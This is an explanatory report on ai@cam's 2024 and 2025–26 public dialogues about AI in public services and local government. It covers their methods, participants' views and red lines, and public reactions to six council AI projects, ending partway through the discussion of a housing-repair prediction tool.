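# The ai@cam public dialogues on AI in public services, run with Hopkins Van Mil

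## How the two dialogues were run

ai@cam is the University of Cambridge's mission on artificial intelligence (AI). It funds research, trains researchers and tries to connect their work to public needs. It has twice commissioned the social research agency Hopkins Van Mil to bring members of the public together to deliberate on AI in public services. The first of these public dialogues (the 2024 dialogue) took place in September 2024, when 40 people in Liverpool and Cambridge considered what AI could do for four of the Missions for Government, the policy goals on which Labour had just taken office. The second (the local government dialogue) ran from November 2025 to May 2026. Ninety-five Cambridgeshire residents took part, and a smaller group of them returned at the end to question researchers whose projects ai@cam was funding.

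### The organisations

The University of Cambridge set up ai@cam in 2023. Neil Lawrence, the university's DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning, chairs it, and Jessica Montgomery is its director. ai@cam's *2024–25 Annual Report* (2025) describes its work as a cycle that starts with public dialogue. ai@cam identifies a problem through conversations with the public and with practitioners, researchers develop a solution, partners test it, and the lessons feed into policy.

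ai@cam commissioned the 2024 dialogue jointly with the Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science, and the Public (KCESP), a Cambridge centre that worked on involving the public in the ethical questions raised by new science. KCESP closed on 31 March 2026 at the end of its first period of funding, and its staff are finishing their work in the Faculty of Education as the Ethics, Science, and the Public project. Hopkins Van Mil designed and facilitated the dialogue, and three of its staff wrote the report, *AI and the Missions for Government* (Harris, Kinsella and Mendez-Sayer, 2024), which describes both the findings and the method.

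ai@cam commissioned the local government dialogue on its own in October 2025, again from Hopkins Van Mil. Pauline Harris worked on this report too, with Henrietta Hopkins and Emma Rigard-Asquith, and it came out in July 2026 as ai@cam's *AI in Local Government* (2026). Lawrence and Montgomery wrote the forewords to both reports.

Before these dialogues, ai@cam had supported another Hopkins Van Mil project, the People's Panel on AI. Hopkins Van Mil and the campaign group Connected by Data ran the week-long panel in London in November 2023, alongside the UK government's AI Safety Summit. The Kavli Centre also supported it. According to KCESP, the panel's twelve members came from a random selection across the UK and drew up recommendations for government, industry, civil society and academia.

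### What counts as a public dialogue

A public dialogue is a facilitated process in which members of the public learn about an issue, question specialists and deliberate on choices that are still open. In Britain, Sciencewise, a government-funded programme started in 2004, helps public bodies run dialogues on science and technology. Its *The Government's Approach to Public Dialogue on Science and Technology* sets out the principles. Some of the deliberation must be face to face. The dialogue must happen early enough to affect the decision, and those who call it must be willing to change their minds. Participants give advice, but ministers or whoever else is responsible make the decision.

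Hopkins Van Mil's 2024 definition closely follows the government's Sciencewise wording, but has only "decisions" where the government's version has future "policy decisions". This small difference suits ai@cam, because a university mission has no policy of its own to make. The ai@cam dialogues are much smaller than the 2012 dialogue that Weeks (2026) describes in *Sciencewise*, which drew contributions from more than 1,000 members of the public. That dialogue was about an IVF technique for preventing mitochondrial disease, and the fertility regulator commissioned it before Parliament legalised the technique in 2015.

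An opinion poll yields "useful quantitative data", according to *Achieving public dialogue*, a free online course from the Open University. Pollsters ask many people the same questions, normally without first giving them a day to learn about the subject. A dialogue gives participants that day but does not produce the same quantitative data.

A public dialogue resembles a focus group, but it seats the public with specialists. The idea is that people reason better about a technology when they can question somebody who knows it. A local consultation kept the two apart. Greater Cambridge Shared Planning's *Public and stakeholder consultation on the use of artificial intelligence in planning* explains that in January 2025 the planning service, which is shared by Cambridge and South Cambridgeshire, held one group for ten members of the public, three of them local councillors, and another for fourteen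 planning professionals and other stakeholders. The organisers separated them so that nobody would feel outranked. In a dialogue, the facilitators have to manage that risk of deference. *Public dialogue*, a guide from the British participation charity Involve, lists among the format's weaknesses that it is "extremely reliant on the skills of facilitators".

Like a dialogue, a citizens' assembly involves learning and discussion, but it usually selects its members by lottery, meets over several weekends and votes on recommendations. The People's Panel, which was randomly selected and produced a list of recommendations, was a small version of an assembly. The ai@cam dialogues mostly collected hopes, worries and conditions, although the last workshop was closer to an assembly because participants worked out an ethical framework for councils.

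### A day in Liverpool and a day in Cambridge

The recruitment company iThoughts found the participants for the 2024 dialogue. It aimed for two groups that broadly resembled the UK population in age, gender, life stage, social grade, household income and ethnicity. It also asked candidates how much they knew about AI and how hopeful they were about it, to get a range of both. Twenty-one people attended in Liverpool and 19 in Cambridge, where two other recruits could not attend. Each participant received £180.

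Before the day, participants looked at a web page about the event, watched a short BBC film introducing AI, and saw videos in which the specialists attending their workshop introduced themselves. The day started at ten with a welcome, ten minutes about ai@cam, and a live poll in which participants used their phones to give words they associated with AI, one concern and one hope. They then joined tables of seven or eight, each with at least one AI specialist and one assigned mission: health, crime and policing, education, or energy and net zero.

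Every table began with a printed list of current problems in its mission area, which Hopkins Van Mil had drawn from the Labour manifesto and from papers by think tanks and other policy bodies. The health list included missed waiting-time targets, burnout among staff and leaking hospital roofs. Participants could add problems, and each picked one or two to discuss in connection with AI. The plan allowed 15 minutes for a specialist's briefing, 15 for discussion in pairs and 40 for discussion by the whole table. A panel of specialists took questions before lunch. In the afternoon everyone moved to a second mission and followed a similar format, without the discussion in pairs. Hopkins Van Mil had also written short "AI stories" as prompts, and told participants that they illustrated ideas in circulation and were not formal case studies.

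The last topic of the day was guardrails, the report's word for the laws, regulators and practices that limit how AI is used. The timetable allowed 50 minutes for it, from 3:00 to 3:50 pm, followed by a repeat of the poll. The demands for regulation in the 2024 report therefore come from the shortest and latest part of a long day, so it makes sense to read them more as a general direction than as a detailed plan.

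The facilitators recorded the discussions and had them transcribed. The reporting team, who had also facilitated at the workshops, analysed the transcripts and met twice to compare their readings. Because they had been in the room, they could better tell a joke from a complaint, which is often difficult from a transcript alone. But their memory of what seemed important on the day could also have influenced their analysis, which nobody outside the team checked.

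### Five days online and two workshops

The local government dialogue involved more people and gave them more time. Hopkins Van Mil set out to recruit about 100 Cambridgeshire residents, again "broadly reflective of the UK population", and 95 joined an online platform for five days in November 2025. They watched videos on what a public dialogue is, what AI is and how councils might use it. They responded to five fictionalised case studies on note-taking in social care, planning, customer contact centres, transport, and identifying people at risk of homelessness. They kept a journal of their everyday dealings with council services and considered where AI might be involved. They also discussed their hopes and concerns, with an AI system supplying the prompts. Participants could post questions for everyone to see. ai@cam answered some of the technical ones and left others to the group.

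On 14 November, two days after the online phase ended, 29 of the 95 participants met in Cambridge. Montgomery explained why ai@cam had commissioned the dialogue. Jennifer Schooling, a professor at Anglia Ruskin University who works on digital innovation in cities, gave examples of councils using AI and described the advantages and drawbacks of these uses. Participants spent most of the day in small groups, turning their first reactions into principles and conditions.

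ai@cam was setting up its AI for Local Government Accelerator, which funds Cambridge researchers to build trial AI systems with councils, and it used the findings from this first phase to shape the criteria for choosing projects. The clearest advantage of the second design over the first is that ai@cam could use the 2025 findings in a decision of its own. In 2024 it could only pass the findings on to a government that had not asked for them.

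Six projects won support. *Public dialogue on AI in local government*, the interim report, had announced the second phase for March 2026, and ai@cam's web page for the full report still gives that month. The full report, however, dates the workshop to 15 May. Twenty-six people took part in this phase, 23 of whom had been at the November workshop. The other three had previously taken part only online, and Hopkins Van Mil added them to better represent lower socio-economic groups, particularly people with experience of social housing. This was a sensible correction, since several of the projects dealt with council tenants.

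The 26 first went back to the online platform, where they watched a video from each project's leader, recorded their reactions and had a second AI-prompted conversation. At the workshop they discussed how their views had changed since November, then heard the project leaders present and questioned them. They then moved between posters, where they could tell each leader directly what they hoped for and what bothered them. The last task of the day was the ethical framework. Its published version also draws on what participants had said in November.

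### What participants meant by AI

Much of what people said in the dialogues depended on the kind of AI they had in mind. A large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT, is a general-purpose system trained on vast amounts of text. It writes an answer piece by piece, predicting what is likely to come next. This lets it do almost any task that involves language, but it can also produce fluent false statements, known as hallucinations. Running an LLM for millions of users takes large data centres, which for most British councils means buying from an American company.

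A task-specific AI is a smaller system built for one defined job. MAPLE, one of the six projects, finds the map inside a planning application, lines it up with the official map and picks out features such as the boundary the applicant drew. It can get a boundary wrong, but nothing in its task would lead it to invent a planning policy. A small team can run it, it uses little energy, and staff can check its output against the original drawing.

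Many participants still equated AI with ChatGPT when they returned in May, even though Lawrence had introduced the subject in a video six months earlier. They assumed that any AI a council might adopt would hallucinate, use a lot of water and energy, and depend on American firms. Opinions changed once the project leaders explained how their systems differed. *Building AI for public services like public infrastructure* (ai@cam, 2026) reports that participants judged the map-reading tool differently from "AI" in the abstract. Some of the worries from the earlier discussions were therefore probably about LLMs and may not apply to every system a council might use. However, the reassurance came from the people building the tools.

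### What such a design can support

Neither dialogue can show how many people in Britain hold a view. Even a random sample of 95 would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and a random sample of 40 about fifteen. These samples were not random, and they came from two cities and one county. NatCen recruited the 33 participants in its *People's Vision for R&D* dialogue (2024) from a random-probability panel, and still declined to draw broader conclusions about the views of particular populations. The ai@cam interim report is less careful, and moves from what participants said to what "the public wants".

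Recruiting to resemble the UK helps with variety, but it did not fully succeed. The appendix to the 2024 report lists nobody over 64 in Liverpool and two in Cambridge. The Cambridge figures cover all 21 recruits, including two who did not attend, so at most two of the 40 participants belonged to an age group that makes up nearly a fifth of the population. This is a weakness because one of the dialogue's conclusions was that services must keep a route open for people who do not use digital tools. Liverpool also had nobody from the two highest social grades, A and B, which cover managers and professionals. The 2026 report has no such table, so readers have to take the phrase "broadly reflective" on trust.

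Each mission also got rather little discussion. If the tables really had seven or eight people, there were about three in each city, and two rounds a day would make roughly a dozen table discussions across four missions. The 2024 report's findings on AI in education, for instance, probably rest on about three 40-minute conversations.

The dialogues were not meant to produce percentages, which is a fair answer to complaints about the number of participants. One stated aim of the local government dialogue was to understand why people's conditions matter to them. Twenty-six people can be enough to discover that a tenant objects to a repairs-prediction tool because the council already knows about her windows and has not mended them. A council can act on that objection without knowing how many tenants share it. Sciencewise goes somewhat further, conceding in its guidance that a dialogue "does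 not claim to be fully representative" but holding that informed participants give strong indications of how the wider public feels. That seems reasonable where the same concern came up in Liverpool, in Cambridge and again a year later among different people with different materials. It is weaker for points that the reports attribute to "some" or "a few" participants, and the reports give no counts for these terms.

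Framing is a separate issue from sample size. Sciencewise advises organisers to start with a broad question, such as how the country should meet its energy needs, rather than whether it should build nuclear power stations. The 2024 discussions started from problems in public services and asked what AI could do about them. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting attention to workloads and staff retention drew the conversation away from job losses, which many participants had raised unprompted at the start. The poll answers in their appendix suggest how large the shift was. In Liverpool, 8 of the 26 concerns typed in at the start of the day were about people losing work, compared with 2 of 23 at the end. These figures count answers, not people, and there were more answers than participants. Some participants may also have chosen not to repeat themselves. Harris and colleagues think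 participants still expressed this worry by insisting that AI should help staff and not replace them. They may be right. Job losses were a prominent concern in both phases of the local government dialogue, which had no list of missions to work through, so it is hard to believe that the Liverpool participants had stopped worrying about them.

ai@cam's own position raises a related difficulty. Its leaders introduced the subject in both dialogues, and in the second they also recorded the opening videos, answered technical questions and funded the projects under discussion. All ten specialists at the 2024 workshops worked at universities, six of them at Cambridge. The list includes researchers in law, ethics and governance, so it was not a panel of enthusiasts, but there was no trade unionist, nurse or police officer to say what a new system does to a working day. Schooling's talk brought in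 an outside view in 2025. Participants were hardly docile in any case, and several asked the project leaders why the job needed AI at all. Still, it would be surprising if the standing of the hosts had no influence on the trust that participants expressed in the university.

Changes of opinion between November and May are even harder to interpret. Participants told the facilitators that AI had spread quickly through their work and private lives in those six months, so they might have grown more worried about its energy use, or more hopeful about what it can do, without taking part in the dialogues. There was no comparison group of residents who did not take part.

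*Rethinking Public Dialogue* (2025), a Royal Society of Arts (RSA) report on pilot projects, describes established approaches to public dialogue as "often costly, small in scale, limited and inflexible in scope" and adds that they can struggle to engage key groups. The online phase of the local government dialogue partly answers this criticism, because it reached more than twice as many people as the 2024 workshops and gave them five days instead of one. An outside evaluator could have examined whether it worked as well as face-to-face discussion. Sciencewise recommends independent evaluation of every dialogue, starting as early as possible, but neither ai@cam nor Hopkins Van Mil appears to have published an evaluation of either of theirs. The 2026 report quotes participants who were pleased with the process, including one who called it "a breath of fresh air", but the people who ran the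 process chose the quotations.

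## What participants would let AI do and what they kept for people

In both dialogues, participants were fairly comfortable with AI that takes over paperwork or looks for patterns in data, and much warier of AI that makes decisions about people. Many wanted nurses, teachers and social workers to spend less time on forms and more with patients, pupils and clients. Few wanted AI to decide who gets a diagnosis, parole or a home. But analysis usually feeds into somebody's decision, so many real uses fall between the two.

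### AI as a co-pilot

In 2024, Harris and colleagues often heard participants say they wanted AI to be a "co-pilot", assisting a human who makes the decision and remains responsible for it. Their examples are checking scans for signs of cancer, tailoring teaching materials to individual children and helping to select police recruits. In each case, the AI would work through the data and a person would decide what to do.

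Participants wanted to keep a person involved for two reasons, judgement and accountability. An AI system has only the information in its data, and people leave things out. A Cambridge participant pointed out that somebody in denial about an eating disorder or a drink problem will not mention it in an online questionnaire, whereas a doctor might work it out face to face. On accountability, ai@cam's full report quotes a participant in the later dialogue as saying "you can't hold AI responsible can you". Somebody has to answer for it if a patient starts a life-changing treatment and the diagnosis turns out to be wrong.

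The argument from judgement depends on how good the AI is, and it would weaken if a system became better than doctors at noticing what patients leave out. The argument from accountability would still hold, but it requires less human involvement, since an official who approves every recommendation without reading it is still formally accountable. Participants in the local government dialogue seem to have recognised this problem, because they wanted councils to protect the time staff spend checking AI's work. ai@cam's *What Local Government Needs from AI* (2025) adds that staff need permission to challenge what the AI recommends.

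The co-pilot idea is also stricter than some summaries of it. *A future vision for AI* (ai@cam, 2024) says participants wanted AI to work "in support of human decision-making, or with human oversight". But an overseer may step in only when the system visibly goes wrong, which is a smaller role than making the decision.

### Health

Participants saw NHS administration as an obvious place to start. They suggested that AI could take notes during appointments and remind patients to reorder prescriptions. It could also predict who was likely to miss an appointment and contact them by the method they usually responded to. Some thought the NHS could introduce this missed-appointment system without consulting anyone. One person in Liverpool compared it to upgrading the existing booking software.

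Participants were also interested in AI that sorts patients by urgency, and some went further than the co-pilot idea allows. One imagined a system that would tell people with colds to take tablets and stay away from the GP. That system would be making decisions about people, and a wrong one could keep somebody with a serious illness from seeing a doctor. The groups did not discuss at length how it would work, so the suggestion probably came more from frustration with waiting times than from a considered exception to the co-pilot idea.

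Most participants expected a clinician to be responsible for both diagnosis and treatment. A few thought that AI with good enough data would be faster and more decisive than several clinicians. One of them, in Cambridge, had a condition that specialists were always reluctant to operate on, apparently because they feared doing more harm than good. If an AI could show with near certainty that surgery would help, this participant said, "sign me up tomorrow". Patients who have suffered because of clinicians' caution may see the choice differently from others. Even then, the AI would only be advising, and a surgeon would still have to agree to operate.

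Several participants worried more about using AI in mental health than in physical health. A mammogram shows whether someone has cancer, one said, but mental illness is much harder to see. They also thought that treatment depended on talking to another person. Some would still let AI identify possible problems and direct people to interim support, often because they knew how long the waiting lists were. However, finding problems early can require constant monitoring. A Liverpool participant who had heard about AI that analyses speech and typing patterns disliked the thought of a computer permanently watching and listening. In both cities, people also feared that smartwatches and similar devices would prompt healthy but anxious people to see a doctor.

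### Crime and policing

Participants were strictest about criminal justice. In both cities they said that AI should not make decisions in this area, and they already had little confidence in the police. They argued that the public should discuss what the police are for before discussing how the police should use AI.

Participants accepted AI that looks for patterns in crime data, for example to intercept fraud or map antisocial behaviour. But they doubted that police forces had enough officers to send to the places it identified, and they feared that AI would be used to target shoplifting rather than tax evasion. Liverpool participants also questioned the data. In their experience the police respond better to crimes reported in affluent areas, so a system trained on police records would learn that bias. Keeping a human in charge does not solve this problem, because the officer reading the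 map sees only the skewed result.

Participants disagreed about facial recognition. They worried that it would misidentify people, especially people of colour, older people, women and children, and that the police would use it against protesters. A Liverpool participant with brown skin and ADHD wondered whether the system would mistake fidgeting for terrorist behaviour. Some still thought a few mistakes were worth it to catch dangerous criminals. Others wanted much higher accuracy first, or said they did not know enough about the risks to have an opinion.

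Participants were clearer that they did not want AI to predict how likely a prisoner was to reoffend, or to influence decisions about parole or prison resources. A specialist had described a system that did both, using data on 130,000 former prisoners, including their age, gender, home area and previous convictions. One of the participants' concerns was that AI would penalise prisoners for coming from deprived areas.

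This objection goes beyond the co-pilot idea, because participants opposed the risk score itself, even if the parole board still made its own decision. They were happy for AI to assess prisoners for learning disabilities or mental health problems and to match them with courses and support, as long as staff provided the support. They cared about the purpose of an assessment as well as who made the final decision.

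### Education and energy

All the education groups were enthusiastic about using AI to relieve teachers of administration. Participants suggested using it for timetables, newsletters to parents, and marking in subjects with clear-cut answers, such as maths and grammar. They also thought schools could use government data to give free meals to every eligible child automatically, so families wouldn't have to apply.

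Participants were more wary of AI that children would use themselves. Many thought that children already spent too much time on screens and wanted school to give them a break. They also saw teaching as a relationship. One said that a system might predict that a child will become an amazing athlete, but only a teacher would know whether the child "had the drive". But some participants thought that children with autism or ADHD might find an iPad easier to deal with than a person, and some liked the idea of a chatbot that is always available to a distressed child. Many others had serious reservations about such a chatbot because the child would be confiding in something unknown.

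Participants also wanted to protect some kinds of human contact for their own sake, a concern that came up again in the local government dialogue. The distinction between paperwork and decisions does not explain their worries about AI tutors, because an AI tutor explaining fractions makes no decision about a child's future.

In energy, where AI would mostly manage equipment, participants were willing to let it act without a human approving each step. They liked the idea of AI balancing supply and demand on the national grid, and of smart meters that automatically adjust a household's energy use to cut its bills. They worried about the electricity that AI itself uses, and that politicians would treat AI as a "quick fix" and put off harder decisions about infrastructure. One Liverpool participant said that talk of autonomous vehicles always made them think, "It would be nice if the trains just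 worked, or the buses." Every group also asked who would pay. Smart systems and insulation are expensive, so households in fuel poverty might be the last to benefit.

### Taking notes and processing planning applications

The five case studies in the local government dialogue covered narrower tasks than the 2024 missions. One concerned Magic Notes, a real product that records a social worker's conversation with a client and drafts the case notes. Participants saw clear benefits. Several used AI transcription in their own jobs and found it very efficient, although they always had to check it. Participants also thought it could help care workers who have dyslexia or repetitive strain injury, or whose first language is not English. But they insisted that staff check and edit the notes and keep the skill of writing their own. AI can miss body language and tone, and sometimes recording is inappropriate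 or the system is down.

Some councils already work in roughly this way. *Magic Notes*, Newcastle City Council's official record of how it uses the tool, explains that practitioners must review every draft before copying it into the case file. They ask for verbal consent before recording. If somebody objects, they use pen and paper instead, and the person's access to care does not change.

Evidence from social workers supports both the participants' hopes and their caution. Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns* describes an evaluation by Rob Procter and Stanislav Zhydkov of the Alan Turing Institute, who analysed feedback from 91 staff in three English councils and their use of the tool during a 2024 trial. A non-native English speaker and a neurodivergent practitioner both praised the tool, but staff had to correct inaccuracies and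 assumptions in its output, which sometimes took a long time. Responsibility is also less settled than participants would like. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, interviewed 39 social workers in 17 councils about AI transcription. *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026) reports that their views on accuracy and on who was responsible for oversight varied widely.

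Magic Notes may also do more than paperwork. According to Community Care, it produces suggested actions as well as a transcript and a summary, though suggestions do not appear in Newcastle's record. A social worker who receives suggested actions is getting advice about what to do for a client, and people who approve of the note-taking may not approve of that.

In planning, participants were happy for AI to do the administrative preparation and to search past applications so that decisions would be more consistent. Planning officers would then contribute their knowledge of the area and the people in it. Many participants thought the planning system was already too complicated and did not want AI to reproduce its bureaucracy. Some pointed out that applicants can also use AI to find justifications for their plans or automate appeals, which could leave officers with more work than before.

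Participants also worried about AI summaries of public objections. A summary of several hundred comments can easily omit the one from a resident with an unusual problem, and it may not show that many of the others come from people with a vested interest. Participants wanted officers to have the original comments to see who was objecting and why. Like the crime map in the 2024 discussions, a summary can influence a decision even when a person makes it.

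### Why potholes were easy and homelessness was hard

Every small group thought that finding potholes would be a particularly valuable use of AI. The system would combine images with traffic data, weather patterns and residents' reports to detect damage early, and bin lorries could collect the images on their normal rounds. Participants saw nothing emotional or moral in the task, but they supported it only if the council also paid for the staff and materials to fill the holes. They also liked the idea of AI managing traffic, though many were uneasy about more cameras in public places. Some also worried that records of people's movements could reveal when they were away from home.

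Participants had mixed reactions to using AI to predict homelessness. Several stressed that becoming homeless can do lasting damage, which is a strong reason to step in early. Others thought that an unexpected offer of help might make people feel targeted or humiliated. Many worried that people who had just left prison, or who had mental health or literacy problems, might find monitoring hard to cope with and might never have actively agreed to it. Participants also disagreed about which data to use. Some argued that protected characteristics, such as race and disability, could help give a fuller picture of a person's risk. Others feared discrimination, including on the basis of characteristics that the law does not protect.

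Both systems combine several kinds of data to find a problem before it gets worse. They differ mainly in what happens when they are wrong. If AI mistakes a shadow for a pothole, a repair crew wastes a journey and sees the mistake immediately. If it wrongly flags a tenant as likely to become homeless, the tenant may have an upsetting conversation with the council. The council may never discover the mistake, because when the tenant keeps the home, it can easily conclude that its help worked.

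A similar disagreement came up at the November workshop, where Jennifer Schooling described AI that predicts which families will need support from social care. Some participants thought it could bring help early. Others feared a self-fulfilling prophecy. A flagged family might get more visits, for example, giving staff more chances to record something worrying, which would then seem to confirm the prediction. The critics also doubted that AI could account for how complicated and individual families are.

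Participants in Liverpool had responded more warmly to a similar idea in 2024. A specialist told them about the city's Building Attachment and Bonds Service, in which community psychologists help parents in difficult situations to keep their children out of care, with a reported success rate of more than 80%. Participants could see AI helping to identify families who needed this support. The comparison with the Cambridgeshire residents is weak evidence because the groups were made up of different people, but the examples they discussed also differed. The Liverpool participants knew what a flagged family would be offered, whereas "support from social care" is vaguer, and a parent might reasonably suspect that it could end in an investigation.

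It is not clear how widely councils use AI in this area. The government acknowledges having "limited information" in its 2026 call for evidence, *AI and other digital technology in children's social care*.

When participants discussed social housing in May 2026, those with experience of housing vulnerability particularly disliked the idea of a system labelling them as vulnerable. Some said they would rather have a council they felt confident approaching themselves.

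### The red lines

ai@cam's interim report records "few hard red lines", meaning uses of AI that participants would rule out whatever the benefits. Many participants said that AI should never make final decisions, although it might recommend a course of action. After further discussion, some groups narrowed this to final decisions about people, or about things that directly affect their lives, especially where vulnerable children or adults are involved. Participants were particularly uneasy about financial decisions, and they also mentioned appeals against school exclusions. But they could imagine AI independently grading the severity of a pothole and sending out a repair team.

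Some participants wanted to keep AI out of entire services, including housing, social services, legal matters, health and benefits. Most thought councils could use it in any service if they met the participants' other conditions.

The interim report also lists red lines on how councils use AI, without indicating how many people supported each one:

- Councils should never use AI tools without residents' knowledge and consent.
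- AI tools should not use data from residents who have not consented to its use.
- The use of AI should not lead to anyone sharing confidential and identifiable information.
- Nobody should trust technology over people. Several participants mentioned the Horizon scandal, in which the Post Office prosecuted sub-postmasters on the evidence of faulty accounting software.
- Councils should not use AI for surveillance.
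- Councils should not use AI where a task needs human traits such as compassion, or where contact with the resident may be an important part of the service.

Taken literally, the consent requirements would rule out some uses that participants liked. A camera on a bin lorry films whoever is in the street, and councils use their legal powers to handle a lot of personal data without asking each resident. Participants may have meant that they wanted to know what was happening and have some say in it, but a council would need a more precise rule.

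ai@cam has treated the line on final decisions as the most important. In its December 2025 article, ai@cam called it the "clearest red line" and used the narrower version, about decisions that directly affect people's lives, with access to services as one of the examples. But the guidance that ai@cam gave to researchers applying to its Accelerator is softer. It asks whether their AI would make recommendations or final decisions of this kind and, if it would make final decisions, how they would ensure meaningful human oversight. An applicant could therefore propose something that participants had ruled out, provided there was a good answer to the second question.

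In the University of Birmingham's *Placecast Episode 20 Kevin Fenning Transcript* (2026), the researcher Kevin Fenning says he has not seen AI make significant decisions for councils, and that it mostly only suggests things. If he is right, a ban on final decisions by AI would change very little for now. It would be more useful to make sure the people who receive the suggestions have the time and confidence to reject them.

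### Getting through to a person

In the remaining case study, on AI in council contact centres, participants' main worry was that residents might never get to speak to a human, even when a human makes the decision. In November 2025 many participants thought such systems were meant to cut costs. They described chatbots and automated phone lines that gave false information, misunderstood regional accents or took them round in circles. A few had had better experiences, but the dominant view was that the technology was not yet good enough to be a resident's first point of contact.

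Participants also questioned the assumption that callers have routine queries. Several phoned the council only after trying its website, Google, ChatGPT or YouTube, so by then they needed a person. Participants thought councils should improve their websites first, and several suggested an AI tool that could search all non-confidential council documents, including meeting minutes.

By May 2026 the criticism of quality had softened. Participants had seen AI tools improve quickly, and ai@cam found them more optimistic that AI could work well in council services. They still wanted easy access to a person. Many described this as the simplest way to make services inclusive, and said that AI should never stand between residents and human contact. Better chatbots would not fully meet this demand, because participants were also worried about isolation, particularly among young, old or vulnerable people.

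The 2024 participants had taken a similar view. They wanted alternatives for people who do not use digital tools and for people who do but would prefer not to deal with AI. One person in Liverpool wanted paper documents to put in a filing system. ai@cam's *Using AI for public benefit* (2024) includes these alternatives under the first of its three messages from the dialogue, that AI should be a co-pilot and not a replacement.

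Some participants in the later dialogue liked the independence and anonymity of doing basic tasks on a screen. In 2024, participants had suggested that victims of domestic abuse or sexual assault might report it through an AI app if they did not want a police officer to question them. Participants expected the app to make reporting easier for people who did not trust the police, but not to increase that trust.

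One participant in the local government dialogue wanted to be able to refuse AI altogether, saying "I don't want any part of it". Newcastle's arrangement shows that refusal can work for note-taking, because a social worker can use a pen instead. Refusing would be much harder with traffic lights, or with a system that searches old planning applications before an officer opens the new one.

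## How participants judged six council AI projects

In May 2026 participants moved from fictionalised case studies to six real projects and questioned the researchers building them. They asked whether each problem was worth solving, whether it needed AI, and whether the council would act on the results. They most readily approved two tools for planning staff and were most concerned about three projects on social housing.

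### How ai@cam chose the projects

The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government funds the Accelerator with £180,000, according to ai@cam's *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). ai@cam opened the call for proposals on 8 December 2025, closed it on 13 February 2026 and announced the six projects on 29 April. Each gets up to £25,000, help from machine learning engineers and up to a year to produce a proof of concept, a trial version to test whether an idea can work. Each project needed a Cambridge researcher as its lead and at least one council as a partner.

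ai@cam says the November findings informed the selection criteria, and part of this is easy to confirm. The published call, ai@cam's *Local Government AI Accelerator*, lists five criteria: public benefit, technical feasibility, the strength of the council partnership, the potential to spread to other councils, and what people could learn even if the AI did not work. Public benefit included meeting the expectations expressed in the dialogue, "particularly regarding human oversight, transparency, and accessibility". Applicants also had to explain why AI was the right tool and how their project fitted with participants' concerns.

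Two of those concerns are missing from the criteria. In November, some participants asked for concrete measures to protect council jobs, and participants also wanted councils to measure and reduce the climate impact of AI. In guidance accompanying the interim results, ai@cam did encourage applicants to consider the effect on staff roles and training, and how a service would continue if the AI failed, but none of the guidance's five points covers energy use.

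The other four criteria could appear in almost any call for research with councils, so they may not have come from the dialogue. It is also impossible to tell how much the dialogue affected the final choice, because ai@cam does not appear to have published the reviewers' scores or the unsuccessful proposals. Councils also influenced the choice. At an event in November 2025, 21 council teams presented problems they wanted help with, and according to ai@cam the chosen projects address priorities that councils identified. The annual report credits both the November and May dialogues with helping to set the criteria, but ai@cam had already chosen the projects by May.

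### The six projects

MAPLE (Map Automation for Planning and Local Efficiency) digitises the maps that people submit with planning applications in Cambridge and South Cambridgeshire. ai@cam's *Cambridge launches AI Accelerator to help local government deploy AI* (2026) reports that specialist officers spend from five minutes to over an hour on each map, and that the team wants to cut this by at least 75%. Participants hoped for smaller backlogs and faster decisions. Their main objection was that the tool could take away entry-level work in the field.

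SHIFT (AI-enabled Surveys for Housing Intelligence and Future Trajectories) helps with the housing trajectory, a forecast of housebuilding that every English council must prepare each year. Greater Cambridge Shared Planning sends about 150 questionnaires to developers, agents and housebuilders. SHIFT would draft the questionnaires, chase replies and analyse the answers. Participants liked the time this could save, especially since every other council has the same task. They worried that AI would favour the majority view and miss unusual answers.

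PRISM (Predictive Risk Intelligence for Social Housing Maintenance) combines data on the condition, energy performance and repair history of homes with data on extreme weather and tenants' vulnerability. It maps the homes most likely to deteriorate. Participants hoped this would lead to earlier repairs and healthier homes, but several said councils already knew about faults and did nothing.

Another project looks for fly-tipping, the illegal dumping of rubbish, using cameras already on bin lorries. AI would spot the waste in the footage and prepare a report for staff to check. Participants were enthusiastic about the cameras and also wanted to use them to find broken street lights, blocked drains and fallen trees. But many thought removing rubbish was a bigger problem than reporting it.

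In the London borough of Camden, people who qualify for social housing bid for available homes under a points system. Researchers are using nearly ten years of de-identified council records to predict how many points a bidder will need. Participants hoped this would give bidders a clearer idea of their chances, but objected that it would not create more homes and might give people false hope. The participants lived in Cambridgeshire, so they were not judging their own council's system, although some had experience of social housing.

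The last project, Human-Oriented AI, is a design framework for an early warning system that the two Cambridgeshire councils are developing to identify tenants who may need support. The framework covers the system's governance, its data and how the views of tenants and staff should shape it. Jennifer Schooling, who had spoken at the November workshop, is a collaborator. Participants hoped staff would respond to any warning by building a relationship with the tenant before taking action. They objected mainly to labelling people as vulnerable.

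### Is the problem real, and does it need AI?

All six projects leave decisions to staff, so none crosses the participants' clearest red line, which was AI making final decisions. Participants therefore had to judge the projects on other grounds.

Participants accepted that the projects addressed real problems for councils, but these were not always residents' priorities. Many said that fly-tipping alone was not a major issue for them, and one asked how much of it went unreported. ai@cam cites more than 1.15 million recorded incidents in England in 2023/24, but that figure does not show how many went unreported. A participant from a village added that people dump rubbish where there are no cameras or neighbours. Another suggested spending the money on cheaper bulky waste collections, because the £40 charge was a lot for people without a suitable car.

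Participants often proposed simpler solutions. Several thought that refuse workers could use the existing cameras to mark the time, place and type of any waste they saw. Workers would probably also be better than AI at recognising when somebody had left a sofa out for a neighbour, a custom that one participant wanted to protect. But crews would have another task on their rounds and could miss things while busy with the bins.

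One participant asked why Camden's bidders needed AI when a website could filter homes by size and accessibility. The project is meant to estimate a bidder's chance of getting a home, which a filter can't do. Still, Camden might achieve much of this by publishing the points that won similar homes in the past.

ai@cam has its own evidence that it is worth asking whether a task needs AI. In a separate programme for university staff, one team set out to automate checks on whether students' choices of exam papers followed the rules. According to ai@cam, the team discovered that it mainly needed an ordinary computer script, although AI was useful for refining and checking the code.

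### Can the council act on what it finds?

The objection to PRISM was based on experience. The tenant whose windows had not been repaired said, "We're capable of raising problems ourselves, and we do, but then nothing happens."

If PRISM correctly predicts that a roof will leak and a housing officer agrees, the council has better information but no more people to do repairs. If the repairs team already has more work than it can handle, the roof might leak before anyone gets to it. Or the team might fix the roof first, and a tenant who has already reported a fault will wait longer.

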